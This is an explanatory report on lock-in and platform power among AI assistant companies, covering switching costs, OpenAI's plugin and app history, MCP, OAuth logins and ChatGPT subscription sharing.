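# Platform lock-in among AI assistant companies: embedded apps, account connections and the value of user activity

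## What would it mean to be locked in to an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, through which people use an AI model. The model is the trained system underneath, and the company can replace it with a newer one while the product stays the same. Since 2023, the companies that run assistants have expanded them beyond chat. Other firms' software now runs inside some assistants, users can link their mail and files to them, and assistant accounts are starting to serve as a login for outside services. A product that other companies build on is a platform, and some earlier platforms became very hard to leave. One argument for the high valuations of AI companies assumes that assistants will also become very hard to leave.

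### Switching costs and network effects

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to a rival. The economist Paul Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to any investment that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with the next. His example is the trouble of closing a bank account and opening one elsewhere. Customers are locked in when such costs keep them with a supplier even though a rival's offer is better. For example, a customer is locked in if they know that another bank pays more interest but stay because moving every standing payment would take a weekend.

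A network effect, by contrast, makes a product more valuable to each user as more people join. The standard example is the telephone, which is more useful when there are more people to call. Buyers of a games console also benefit when others buy the same one, because studios then write more games for it. Klemperer calls this an indirect network effect.

Multi-homing means using, or building for, several competing platforms at once. For example, a driver might keep two ride-hailing apps open and take whichever fare comes first. A driver who uses only one app is single-homing. A walled garden is a platform whose owner decides which services users can reach inside it and on what terms. The games console is also a walled garden, because its maker chooses which games will run on it.

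Whether a customer stays comes down to a comparison. A user stays if

value of present service − its price + switching cost ≥ value of rival − its price

with everything measured in money over the same period. Suppose an assistant is worth $360 a year to someone and costs $240, a net gain of $120. A rival at the same price would be worth $420 to the same person, a net gain of $180. With no switching cost the user leaves. Now suppose that moving means several evenings of re-uploading files and rewriting instructions, and that the user would pay $90 to avoid them. The left side rises to $210 and the user stays, although the rival is better by $60 a year. There is also $30 of slack. The present supplier could raise its yearly price by that much, or let the service get worse by the same amount, and still keep this customer.

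The condition also holds, with a switching cost of zero, for anyone whose current assistant is already the best one for them. So staying with an assistant does not show that people are locked in. Showing lock-in requires knowing what they would do if they had a better offer, which is much harder to observe.

The user bears the switching cost once but benefits from the better service every year. Over two years, the rival's advantage in the example comes to $120, which is more than the $90 switching cost, so the user should switch. The decision therefore depends heavily on how long the user expects the rival's lead to last. Where companies replace their models every few months, a sensible person might stay with their current service because they expect the lead to end soon. The comparison also assumes that the user must choose one service. Someone who keeps a free account with the rival and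 uses it for the tasks it does better has largely avoided being locked in.

Companies anticipate this, so they compete hardest for customers who are not yet attached to anyone. Klemperer describes the usual result as a bargain followed by a rip-off, with low prices or introductory offers at first and high prices once the customer is tied. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly makes up for the later overcharge. In most of the models he surveys, buyers do worse than that and sellers earn higher profits, though he concedes that convincing evidence from real markets was scarce and relies on a few laboratory experiments. He also describes an opposing effect. A firm that must charge old and new customers the same price is tempted to set it high and profit from its existing customers. A newcomer can then charge less to attract people who have no supplier yet and therefore face no switching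 cost.

### One user's history and everybody else's presence

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, points to the most obvious source of switching costs in assistants: with repeated use, conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files pile up with one provider. All of this is stickiness for one user. If half of ChatGPT's users left tomorrow, what it has stored about a person who remained would be exactly as useful to that person as before. A telephone whose owner's friends had all cancelled their lines would be close to useless. (One could count stored history as part of the value of the present service instead of as a switching cost, since the assistant may answer better with it. The sum is the same as long as it goes in once.)

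In their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, Klemperer and Joseph Farrell explain that switching costs give a seller power over the same buyer later, while network effects give it power over other buyers. If only stored history keeps customers from leaving, a rival can win them one at a time. In the example above, it could do so with a discount of a little over $30, or with a tool that imported the old files and cut the cost of moving from $90 to below $60. To overcome a network effect, a rival has to persuade many people to move together, and each of them has a reason to wait for the rest. A network can then win because people expect it to and join for that reason. Klemperer calls this tipping, and it gives early adopters far more influence over the outcome than later ones.

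Storing users' personal history might let an assistant company charge its existing users more, but it gives new users no reason to choose the biggest assistant. For that the company needs a network effect, which an assistant's memory doesn't create by itself. The company could get one if a large audience drew in app makers whose apps then drew in more users, or if it trained its models on users' conversations and this improved the models for everybody.

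### What earlier platforms controlled

Apple opened its App Store in 2008. It controlled which software could reach an iPhone and took a commission on sales. Customers could not move the apps they had bought to a phone running Google's Android, so they faced a switching cost. The number of iPhone owners also attracted developers, which created an indirect network effect.

Facebook let outside developers build apps on its social network from 2007 and soon afterwards let people log in to other websites with their Facebook account. It controlled the list of a person's friends and the feed through which an app could spread among them. App makers who depended on that feed could lose much of their audience when Facebook changed its rules.

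In 2017 WeChat, the Chinese messaging app owned by Tencent, added mini-programs, which are small programs from other companies that open inside WeChat without a separate installation. Tencent controls the login, the payment system and how users find the programs. Of the three, this looks most like what assistant companies are now attempting. But people were on WeChat and Facebook because their friends and families were there, whereas most people use an assistant alone.

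AI assistants may have more control than earlier platforms over which companies their users deal with. In *The Birth of a New Platform*, Haldar, a developer who built a test app for ChatGPT, found the experience much like the early days of Apple's App Store, with rough tools and no clear way to make money. But a phone user who wants to look at houses taps the icon of a property company they already know, whereas a ChatGPT user says what they want and the assistant may pick the company.

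### OpenAI's first two stores

OpenAI has tried to build a store of outside software before. In March 2023 it launched ChatGPT plugins, add-ons that let the assistant use other companies' services. Gizmodo reported that Expedia, Instacart and Kayak were among the firms that made them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that plugins did not have product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. (OpenAI later asked the publisher to take the interview down.) Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, wrote in June 2023 that he used OpenAI's own browsing and coding tools every day but had not kept using any outside company's plugin. He quoted another developer, Matt Rickard, who argued that people who know what they want can get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer a chat towards it.

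In November 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up without writing code, and in January 2024 it opened a GPT Store to distribute them. A custom GPT can include instructions, reference files, and a choice of tools and outside connections, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then phased out plugins, and a notice on its developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, announced that users could start no new plugin chats from 19 March 2024 and could continue old ones only until 9 April. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's reason, that GPTs could by then do everything plugins did and more.

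More people built GPTs than had built plugins, but GPTs may not have had many more users. A participant in a 2025 forum thread, *GPTs updates. What can we expect in the future?*, thought that people loved building GPTs for themselves and seldom used anyone else's. If this one person's impression is right, the store never had much of an indirect network effect, because another million GPTs would add little for a user who only opened their own. GPTs also have no access to ChatGPT's saved memory or to earlier conversations, so every chat with one starts without the user's history.

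OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs too. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish them. In most workspaces on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, creation ended on 26 October 2026 and existing GPTs are due to stop working on 11 December. Those dates are for Enterprise, but GPTs are being retired on all other plans as well. OpenAI wants makers to convert their GPTs into "plugins", an old name it now uses for something new. Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, dates the name's return to July 2026, when OpenAI renamed its app directory the Plugin Directory. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that people who can use a public GPT today may not get access to the plugin that replaces it.

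ChatGPT had a very large audience when it offered plugins and again when it offered GPTs, but the audience alone did not produce a lasting store. Developers also face switching costs, which a platform's owner can impose. A company that wrote a plugin in 2023 and a GPT in 2024 has now had to start again twice without leaving OpenAI.

### Who competes, and what each starts with

Unlike Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic had no older mass-market product through which to distribute an assistant. In June 2026, Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used at least one assistant, and weighted the answers to match the AI-using population. She defines a person's main assistant as the one that handles most of their tasks.

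| Assistant | Company's older products | Have heard of it | Used it in past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | None | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini (Google) | Search, Android, Gmail | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Windows, Office | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% |

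Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek each had a share below 2% as a main assistant. Apple, which makes the iPhone and its voice assistant Siri, was not among the eight that Zou compared.

A company's older products seem to help get people to try its assistant, but they seem to do much less after that. About two thirds of the people who had used ChatGPT in the past month made it their main assistant. The share was a third for Gemini, a fifth for Claude, and about 3% for Meta AI, which is built into some of the most widely used apps in the world. Microsoft's advantage works through employers. Only 28% of Copilot's paying users pay for it themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's, and an employee whose company has chosen Copilot may not get to decide whether to stay or switch, because the employer decides. The survey covers one country and recruited from an online panel, and ChatGPT's lead could be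 due to a better product, locked-in users, or some of both.

### MCP and OAuth

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explained at the launch in November 2024 that every new data source had previously needed its own connector. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred services could therefore require a thousand connectors. With a common standard, each assistant and each service needs only one, or 110 in total. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares the standard to USB-C, the plug that fits most devices. The service runs a program called an MCP server, which gives the assistant a list of the things it can do, each described in ordinary language. The model picks one, the assistant sends the request, and the server returns the result to the conversation. In December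 2025 Anthropic gave the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. By then ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all supported it, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025). The apps that run inside ChatGPT also build on it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). This wide support is slightly surprising on Klemperer's account, since compatibility tends to cancel the advantage of a large customer base and big firms often resist it. One possible reason for the support is that MCP makes the connections compatible but leaves each user's history with the assistant they already use.

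OAuth, which is older and not specific to AI, lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the version in general use. When someone connects a mailbox to an assistant, the assistant sends them to the mail company's own page, where they log in and approve a list of permissions, such as reading messages but not sending them. The mail company then issues the assistant a token, a string of characters that grants only those permissions and that the user can cancel later. The token works only for that assistant, so anyone who switches to another has to grant the permissions again. This takes a minute or two for a single mailbox and longer for a company whose IT department must approve every connection.

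## How do other companies' apps run inside an assistant, and who controls them?

An embedded app is another company's software running inside an assistant. OpenAI has gone furthest with these, though its terms can be confusing. *Plugins in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for users, defines an app as a connection between ChatGPT and an outside service such as Slack. A plugin is the package that a user installs. It can contain several apps along with skills, which are written instructions for carrying out a task. Plugin extensions are the parts of a plugin that users can see and click on, such as a full-screen map. In 2025 OpenAI called the whole package an app, and developers built one with a toolkit named the Apps SDK.

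### One search for a home

At the launch in October 2025, OpenAI demonstrated an app from the property website Zillow. The app showed homes in Pittsburgh on an interactive map inside the chat and handled follow-up requests such as "Only with a garden", according to The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents*. OpenAI's *Plugins*, the technical documentation for developers, works through a similar property app, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) covers what information leaves ChatGPT. Together, these sources can be used to trace what each company learns from a single search.

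Suppose someone has been talking to ChatGPT for weeks about a new baby and a job offer in Pittsburgh, and now asks for three-bedroom houses there under $400,000.

ChatGPT first decides whether to use an outside app, and which one. If the user names Zillow, ChatGPT uses Zillow. Otherwise the model can pick from the plugins the user has installed or suggest one they haven't. It can use what it remembers about the user to judge whether an app would help and to word the request. Zillow receives nothing at this stage, so if the model picks a rival property site or answers without an app, Zillow never finds out that there was a buyer.

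The first time someone uses an app, ChatGPT asks them to connect it, tells them what types of data the app's maker may receive and shows them the maker's privacy policy, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). A real estate app may not need a login to show public listings, but to show saved homes, it needs the user to grant access to their account through OAuth. OpenAI encrypts and stores the resulting token and attaches it to later requests without showing it to the model. The app's maker can then identify which customer is making each request.

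Next the model fills in the inputs of the app's search tool, which might be the city, the maximum price and the number of bedrooms. The app maker's server receives those values, but nothing about the baby or the job offer unless the model includes it in the request. The server sends back the matching listings as data. OpenAI has both the request and the reply, since its model writes one and reads the other.

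The user then asks which of the houses are in a particular school's zone. In OpenAI's example, the app's search tool can't filter by school zone, so the model narrows down the listings itself and sends the ID numbers of the remaining houses to a second tool, which only displays results. The property company sees its app return, say, twenty houses and then get a request to display six of them, whereas on its own website it might have recorded that this customer cared about a school.

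The server also supplies a small web page with the map and the listing cards, and ChatGPT displays it in an isolated frame within the conversation. The frame can connect only to web domains that the app maker has declared. The page can send the user's clicks to the app maker's server, so the app maker can learn which houses the user opened. It can also send the user's selections to the model. To pay for something, the user normally follows a link to the app maker's own site, and from then on the app maker deals with the customer directly.

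Much of this is good for privacy. Few people would want a property company to read weeks of their conversations because they once asked about houses. But it also means OpenAI knows what the customer wanted, which apps the model didn't choose and what the chosen app returned, while each app maker knows only about the requests its app received. Search engines have had a similar advantage over the websites they link to, but a website's owner can track everything visitors do there after they click. An embedded app may handle only one step of a conversation, after which its maker receives no further information.

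### What OpenAI requires of an app maker

To list a plugin in ChatGPT's public directory, a company must first prove its identity to OpenAI and then upload the plugin, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. If the plugin connects to a server, the company must also provide a working test account, a video walkthrough, five example requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should decline. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long a review will take and asks developers not to request a faster one. A company can appeal a rejection by replying to the rejection email.

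Once the plugin is public, OpenAI scans its server every day. A new tool stays hidden until it passes automated checks. If the company behind the plugin rewrites a tool's description, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes. The data that the tools return comes live from the company's server and skips these checks, so a shop can change its prices without OpenAI's approval. To move the server to a different web domain, the company must submit a new plugin and go through review again. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI reserves the right to reject or remove any plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice".

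OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* contain the main rules. Many are predictable, such as bans on impersonation, gambling and counterfeit goods. Others affect how much an app maker can earn and how independently it can act.

Under OpenAI's rules, plugins should offer functions that are "not natively supported by the products' built-in capabilities". An app that meets this requirement can later fail it because OpenAI has added a feature. On 29 September 2026, the day it opened ChatGPT to fuller outside apps, OpenAI launched its own tools for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper (2026) tested them in *Vibe Check* and described them as meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Canva, whose products include presentation software, was one of OpenAI's first partners. The rule gives OpenAI grounds to reject a slide-making plugin, though it may never use them.

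The model reads a plugin's description when it chooses among tools, so a developer could try to win business by writing instructions into it. OpenAI forbids this, giving the example of "instructing the model to prefer one plugin over others", and tells developers to avoid tool names such as "best" or "official". These rules benefit both users and honest developers. A developer also can't use a plugin to instruct the model to call another company's plugin to finish a job. An airline and a hotel chain that send each other customers on the web could not link their plugins inside ChatGPT, and would have to hope that the model chose to use both.

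When a feature is also on the company's website, the guidelines state that "you must not provide a worse version through your plugin". The company also may not charge ChatGPT users more, though it can run temporary discounts elsewhere. These rules stop an app maker from holding back its best features to draw people to its own site, and from recovering the cost of serving ChatGPT by raising prices there. They protect users from a bad deal, but they also take away two of the ordinary ways a seller can push back against a powerful distributor.

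On payment, plugins may conduct commerce "only for physical goods". A music service can let its subscribers sign in and use what they have already paid for, but it can't display its subscription plans, promote an upgrade or link to a page where someone could buy one. A shop selling shoes may sell them, normally by sending the buyer to its own website, where it handles payment, tax and refunds. (OpenAI lets a few selected marketplaces take payment inside the chat.)

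OpenAI seems willing to make exceptions. The guidelines prohibit executing crypto transfers and investment trades, yet OpenAI's help page has instructions for users whose trade through the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is pending or unclear. OpenAI may have changed the rule or waived it, and its technical documentation allows kinds of commerce that it has "explicitly enabled" for a particular plugin. App makers therefore can't rely as much on the published rules to predict what a competitor will be able to do.

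The rules on data match the technical design. An app maker's server "must not pull, reconstruct, or infer the full chat log". Tools may not request conversation history just because it might be useful. Companies may track query patterns, timestamps or IP addresses only if they disclose the tracking, keep it narrow and let users control it.

OpenAI controls app design less tightly. An app can appear as a card in the conversation, a row of cards, a floating window or a full screen, and ChatGPT's message box stays available even when the app fills the screen. OpenAI also advises developers to make their tools useful without an interface, so that the model can finish a task in products that don't display one. The user then reads the answer in the assistant's words, and the app maker's brand may barely appear. OpenAI has also loosened its rules on embedding other web pages in apps. Its technical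 documentation strongly discouraged this, but the current guidelines let a company embed pages from its own domain, including a complete existing editor, as long as it justifies each one.

### Who gets seen

Once a plugin is approved, the company can publish it in the directory, but few people will come across it there by chance. Users can find it through a direct link or by searching for its name. It appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it, and under the review requirements, "Developers cannot request enhanced distribution." OpenAI says it promotes plugins based on usefulness and user satisfaction, both of which it judges itself. Some plugins also carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge from a review programme for developers OpenAI has selected.

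An OpenAI employee, answering a developer in the forum thread *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, said the directory listings were "fairly manual" at the time. He added that a recommendation system could use people's memories, the facts ChatGPT stores about them, to personalize its choices. Outside companies could not build such a system for ChatGPT because they don't have those memories.

Suggestions inside conversations probably matter more than the directory. In December 2025, OpenAI was experimenting with using the conversation, how people use apps, and the user's preferences to choose which app to suggest. ChatGPT now uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant, and it can suggest ones that the user hasn't installed. OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gives each signal. Its guidelines include a fair-play rule for app makers, but in them OpenAI makes no matching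 commitment about how it will rank two rivals or treat a plugin that competes with its own products.

OpenAI has the most power over app makers that users don't ask for by name, which are also the companies with the most to gain from being in ChatGPT. A person who already uses Zillow can install its plugin and ask for it by name, and OpenAI can do little to prevent this short of removing the plugin. When someone asks for a house without a company in mind, the model chooses the app, and it may call only one, whereas a page of search results might show ten property sites.

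In workplace accounts, employers have much of the control over apps. Administrators can make a plugin available, install it for everyone or disable it. On the Enterprise plan, they can set different rules for different roles, and new workspaces start with only selected apps switched on. An app maker may therefore need approval from the customer's IT department as well as OpenAI.

### From seven partners to a place in the sidebar

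OpenAI launched apps in ChatGPT on 6 October 2025 with seven pilot partners it had chosen: Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. The apps were available to logged-in users everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Other developers could build and test apps from the same day but couldn't publish them. On 13 November, OpenAI extended the preview to business and education accounts.

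On 17 December 2025 OpenAI opened app submissions to all developers and added an app directory to ChatGPT. The first approved apps were due to appear gradually in the new year. At this stage, apps ran inside a conversation, and a user could open one by mentioning it, picking it from a menu or accepting a suggestion.

By mid-2026 OpenAI had reorganised its apps as components of larger packages called plugins, and one directory served both ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent. (Timms dated the name "Plugin Directory" to July 2026, but OpenAI was already using it in its security paper in June.) For app makers, the main practical change was the addition of skills, which let a company supply a procedure as well as a connection. For instance, a plugin for project updates could fetch the week's messages from Slack and tell the model how to turn them into a report.

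The plugin extensions of 29 September 2026 gave some apps a more permanent place in ChatGPT, with an icon in its redesigned sidebar. Clicking the icon opens the app in full screen, with the assistant available alongside to help. *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026), published by the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that developers could also build viewers for their own file types, and that OpenAI was changing how it ranks and recommends plugins. OpenAI also began supporting a proposed addition to MCP that lets a plugin start a task when something happens elsewhere. For example, a new item on a project board could prompt ChatGPT to read the linked documents and draft a plan while the user is away. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) named Adobe among the companies that could now offer their software within ChatGPT.

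A sidebar icon partly removes the difference that Haldar saw between phones and assistants. Someone who clicks it has chosen the company before saying what they want, as a phone user does, so the model doesn't choose one for that visit. An app maker with loyal customers should welcome this. OpenAI gives up some influence over individual requests in exchange for having people do more of their work inside ChatGPT.

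OpenAI advertised an audience of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) offered developers access to 1.2 billion weekly users. Both figures include people who could open an outside app but don't.

### What an app maker can take to another assistant

In *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) worry that an assistant improves as it collects data about a person's work, that better results bring in more users and more data, and that leaving becomes harder. They see open protocols such as MCP as the remedy, writing that "Protocols prevent lock-in." OpenAI made a related promise in October 2025, when it told developers that apps built with its SDK could run anywhere that adopted the standard. That promise holds for some parts of an app but not others.

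| Part of an embedded app | Does it carry over from ChatGPT? |
|---|---|
| Server and tools | Yes, to any assistant that supports MCP |
| Skills | Yes, to assistants that read the same skills format |
| Interface built to the shared MCP Apps standard | Yes, to assistants that support that standard |
| Customers' records on the app maker's own server | Yes, they never left |
| ChatGPT-only features, such as its payment sheet and file picker | No, the app needs a substitute |
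| Approval, directory listing and Verified badge | No |
| Position in ChatGPT's rankings and suggestions | No |
| Users' installations and authorisations | No, each user has to connect again |

Most of an app's engineering probably carries over to other assistants. OpenAI has also made the interface more portable over time. ChatGPT still accepts OpenAI's own commands from existing apps for jobs such as passing search results to the displayed page. The MCP Apps standard now covers the same jobs, and OpenAI tells developers to use the shared commands in new apps. It advises them to add ChatGPT-only features afterwards, with a fallback for assistants that lack them, which suggests that it isn't trying to lock developers in.

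One of OpenAI's own plugins helps programmers build with its models. OpenAI describes versions of it for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and for Cursor, another company's code editor. Both versions include the skills and the server that looks up OpenAI's documentation, but not the connector to OpenAI's developer platform.

Packaging was another obstacle until recently. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explained that a developer with one server and one skill still had to describe them differently for every assistant. Gules writes in *Agent Plugins Explained* that his company, Upstash, had ended up with four plugins for the single server of Context7, a service that supplies AI agents with up-to-date software documentation. On 6 August 2026, GitHub, Amazon's cloud business, Cursor's maker Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and the web company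 Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for such packages.

Kirschner (2026), who helps maintain the format, explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that it deliberately covers only skills and MCP servers. Each assistant's maker decides how people find and install plugins, what permissions plugins need, how they look and which publishers to trust. The first version also leaves out interface extensions, because products handle them too differently. Most of what OpenAI controls through its directory and rules therefore falls outside the standard. The five products Kirschner lists as compatible, including Codex, are mainly tools for programmers, so they are better evidence about moving a coding plugin than about moving a property search from ChatGPT to Gemini.

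Claude and Gemini both support MCP, so a property company could offer the same server to their users. Anthropic originated both MCP and the skills format but is not among the developers of Agent Plugins, as it-daily's *A Common Standard for AI Agents* points out. Claude Code has its own plugin system, and a converter can translate the common format into it. Google became a maintainer of Agent Plugins on the day the format was published, and announced in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that it was starting to build the format into its products. It began with two products for developers, not with the Gemini app. OpenAI wants to make it easy to bring plugins over from elsewhere, and the index to its *Plugins* includes a guide to converting a Claude Code plugin into one for OpenAI.

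An open standard might also strengthen the company that hosts the apps. In *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that MCP lowers switching costs for the connection itself. But they note that each host keeps some control over the choice of model, the logins and the user experience. They call this a "standard-as-moat dynamic", where a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. They discuss the idea in only a few lines and offer no measurements to support it. chiefmartec's *MCP is making integration universally abundant* similarly argues that easy connections make platforms more important strategically.

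The argument holds for app makers, because when connecting an app takes little work, many companies do it and each becomes easier to replace. OpenAI needs a property site that is the only one with an app in ChatGPT, but once twenty sites have apps, they need OpenAI to recommend them. An app maker can take its server to another assistant, but this helps very little because the customers who came through ChatGPT's suggestions stay with ChatGPT.

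MCP gives OpenAI power over the companies inside ChatGPT, but much less protection from rival assistants. According to chiefmartec, established software platforms used to win because young companies connected to them first and often had no time or money left for a new one. MCP removes much of that burden, so a small assistant can offer many of the same apps as a large one. This weakens the indirect network effect that protected the iPhone and the games consoles, since users have little reason to choose ChatGPT for apps that they can also get in Claude.

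That could change if apps came to depend on features that only ChatGPT has. Google's Android phone system is the usual cautionary example. Its code is open, but phone makers that wanted any of Google's apps had to preinstall all of them, and many outside apps came to rely on Google's own background services, according to *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*. OpenAI has taken a small step in this direction by publishing specifications for restaurant bookings, requests for quotes from local tradespeople and product purchases that run through ChatGPT's own screens. A restaurant app that took most of its bookings this way would be harder to move to another assistant. The parallel with Android is weak for now, because few sellers have access to ChatGPT's payment sheet and OpenAI does not ask anyone in its guidelines to stay off other assistants.

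OpenAI's power over app makers also depends on whether their customers use other assistants. If people use only ChatGPT, a property company that wants to reach them through an assistant has to accept OpenAI's terms, even though its server would work just as well with other assistants. Zou's survey figures imply that at least 63% of American assistant users had used both ChatGPT and Gemini in the past month. A property company that lost access to ChatGPT could still reach those people through Gemini if they also look for houses there.

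## What does an AI company gain when people sign in elsewhere with its account?

Many websites let visitors log in with a Google, Apple or Facebook account instead of creating a new password. The company that provides the account is called an identity provider. OpenAI became one in the summer of 2026, when a few software companies added a "Continue with ChatGPT" button to their login pages. Since the end of September, some ChatGPT subscribers have also been able to use their plan's AI allowance inside other companies' products. Users approve this separately from the login, and it seems much more likely than the login to keep them with OpenAI.

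### A login, step by step

Supabase, which hosts databases for software developers, was one of the first companies to add the button. Its login page lists ChatGPT next to GitHub and email, according to Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026). A developer who clicks the ChatGPT option goes to OpenAI, which shows them the identity information it will share. If they approve, they arrive in Supabase's dashboard without typing a password. Supabase creates an account for anyone who doesn't have one. If an account with the same email address already exists, Supabase adds ChatGPT as another way to log in.

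The login can also begin inside ChatGPT. According to Supabase's *Sign in with ChatGPT beta*, the developer adds the Supabase plugin from the directory, signs in with one click and approves a list of what the plugin can access. They can cancel the connection later from Supabase's dashboard.

The login itself gives the outside service only the user's name, email address and profile picture, if they have one, according to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*. The service doesn't receive their conversations, memory, files or billing information.

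A company that wants more than the login shares must request it separately. For example, HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, can ask for access to a customer's ChatGPT Ads account. A website built with ChatGPT's Sites tool can ask to use the apps a visitor has connected to ChatGPT. Granting such a request could expose far more than the login does, since a visitor's connected apps may include their email.

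| Permission | What the outside company gets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Name, email address, profile picture | No conversations, memory, files or billing information |
| Access to particular data | Whatever the user approves, such as a ChatGPT Ads account | The user's own permissions and their employer's settings still apply |
| Subscription sharing | AI usage from the user's paid plan | The user sets a cap, and the company sees no conversations or memory |

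OpenAI collects considerably more than the outside company does. For each login, it may record the user's account identifiers and email address, the application they are entering, the permissions it requested, which of those they approved, and whether the login succeeded. It may also record their IP address, approximate location, and browser and device details. OpenAI says it uses this data to authenticate the user, apply their organisation's settings, complete the authorisation and protect the login. It could tell from these records that someone opens a database service most mornings and a marketing tool on Fridays, but not what they do in either.

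Employers also have some control over the login. OpenAI turns it on by default for organisations that have set no identity policy, and their administrators can allow or block particular applications. The outside company's own security rules still apply. *Sign in with ChatGPT is now available on Vercel* (Roberts, Bórquez and Dodds, 2026) explains that a team that requires two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) keeps that requirement for members who sign in through ChatGPT.

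### From a survey to six partners

OpenAI took more than a year to get this far. On 27 May 2025, Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI may soon let you 'sign in with ChatGPT' for other apps* that the company had put up a web page to find out which developers might want such a login. ChatGPT had roughly 600 million monthly users at the time. According to Windows Report's *Soon, you'll be able to "Sign in with ChatGPT" on third-party apps*, OpenAI asked developers how many users they had, how they charged for AI features, and whether they already used its API. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests directly to another's, in this case to OpenAI's models, usually for a fee per request. The question about charging suggests that OpenAI was already considering who would pay for AI in other companies' products.

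Earlier that month, OpenAI had tested the login in a version of Codex that runs in a text-only window, where developers could link their ChatGPT account to their API account. OpenAI gave Plus subscribers who did so $5 in API credits, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan $50.

In April 2026 the login still worked only in Codex tools, according to Puter's *OpenAI OAuth*. Vercel and Supabase announced it on 29 July, and on 2 August OpenAI confirmed six launch partners, as Firerun reported. They were Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel. All six make software for work, unlike Spotify and Zillow, consumer services that had apps in ChatGPT from the day apps launched there. OpenAI also accepts the login on its training site, OpenAI Academy, and on websites built with ChatGPT. Any other company that wants to offer the login has to fill in a form and wait.

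### How hard is it to give up a login?

Facebook, Apple and Google have for years let people sign in to other companies' services with their accounts, and two episodes suggest what it means to depend on such a login. When Facebook's services failed for about six hours in October 2021, people who used their Facebook account to sign in to other websites had trouble getting into those too. In September 2020, during a legal fight with Apple over App Store payments, Fortnite maker Epic Games warned its players that Apple would soon stop them from signing in to Epic with their Apple accounts, and told them to make sure they had a working email address and password. Apple then let the login continue.

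An identity provider can therefore lock people out of services it doesn't own, which gives it some power over the companies that run them. But Epic's players needed only a few minutes to protect themselves. Apple's login can be harder to give up, because it lets people hide their email address by using one that Apple creates, which forwards messages to their real address. A service that has only the forwarding address can't reach the customer without Apple's help. OpenAI passes on the email address from the user's ChatGPT account, so the service can contact the user directly and could offer another way to sign in.

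Neither episode shows how many people have kept a Facebook or Apple account only to log in elsewhere. Some probably have, and OpenAI may end up with users like that too. But services often offer several logins, which makes it easier not to depend on one. Firerun expects most of Supabase's developers to keep signing in with GitHub or email.

A more basic reason to doubt that the login will stop people from changing assistants is that they can keep it when they leave. OpenAI offers it to free as well as paying ChatGPT users. Someone who cancels their ChatGPT subscription and pays Anthropic instead can still sign in to Notion with a free ChatGPT account, so the login makes switching assistants hardly any more difficult.

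OpenAI still keeps a person like this as a registered user who might come back, and it continues to learn which products they log in to. The login also makes plugins easier to connect, so people may connect more of them. Puter treats the ChatGPT login as equivalent to signing in with Google, and as separate from any right to use a person's plan. A Google login lets people into a website, but the website still has to pay for whatever it offers them.

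### Spending a ChatGPT plan in someone else's product

A company that builds AI into its product normally pays for access to a model through an API. The model's maker charges for each token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. (OAuth's access tokens are unrelated.) The company then has to recover the cost from its customers, some of whom already subscribe to ChatGPT and so pay for AI twice.

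On 29 September 2026, OpenAI opened a limited preview of subscription sharing, which can spare subscribers a second payment for AI usage in other apps. Eligible Plus and Pro subscribers can let a participating app use the AI allowance included in their plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). When the app uses an OpenAI model to carry out a subscriber's request, OpenAI deducts the usage from that allowance.

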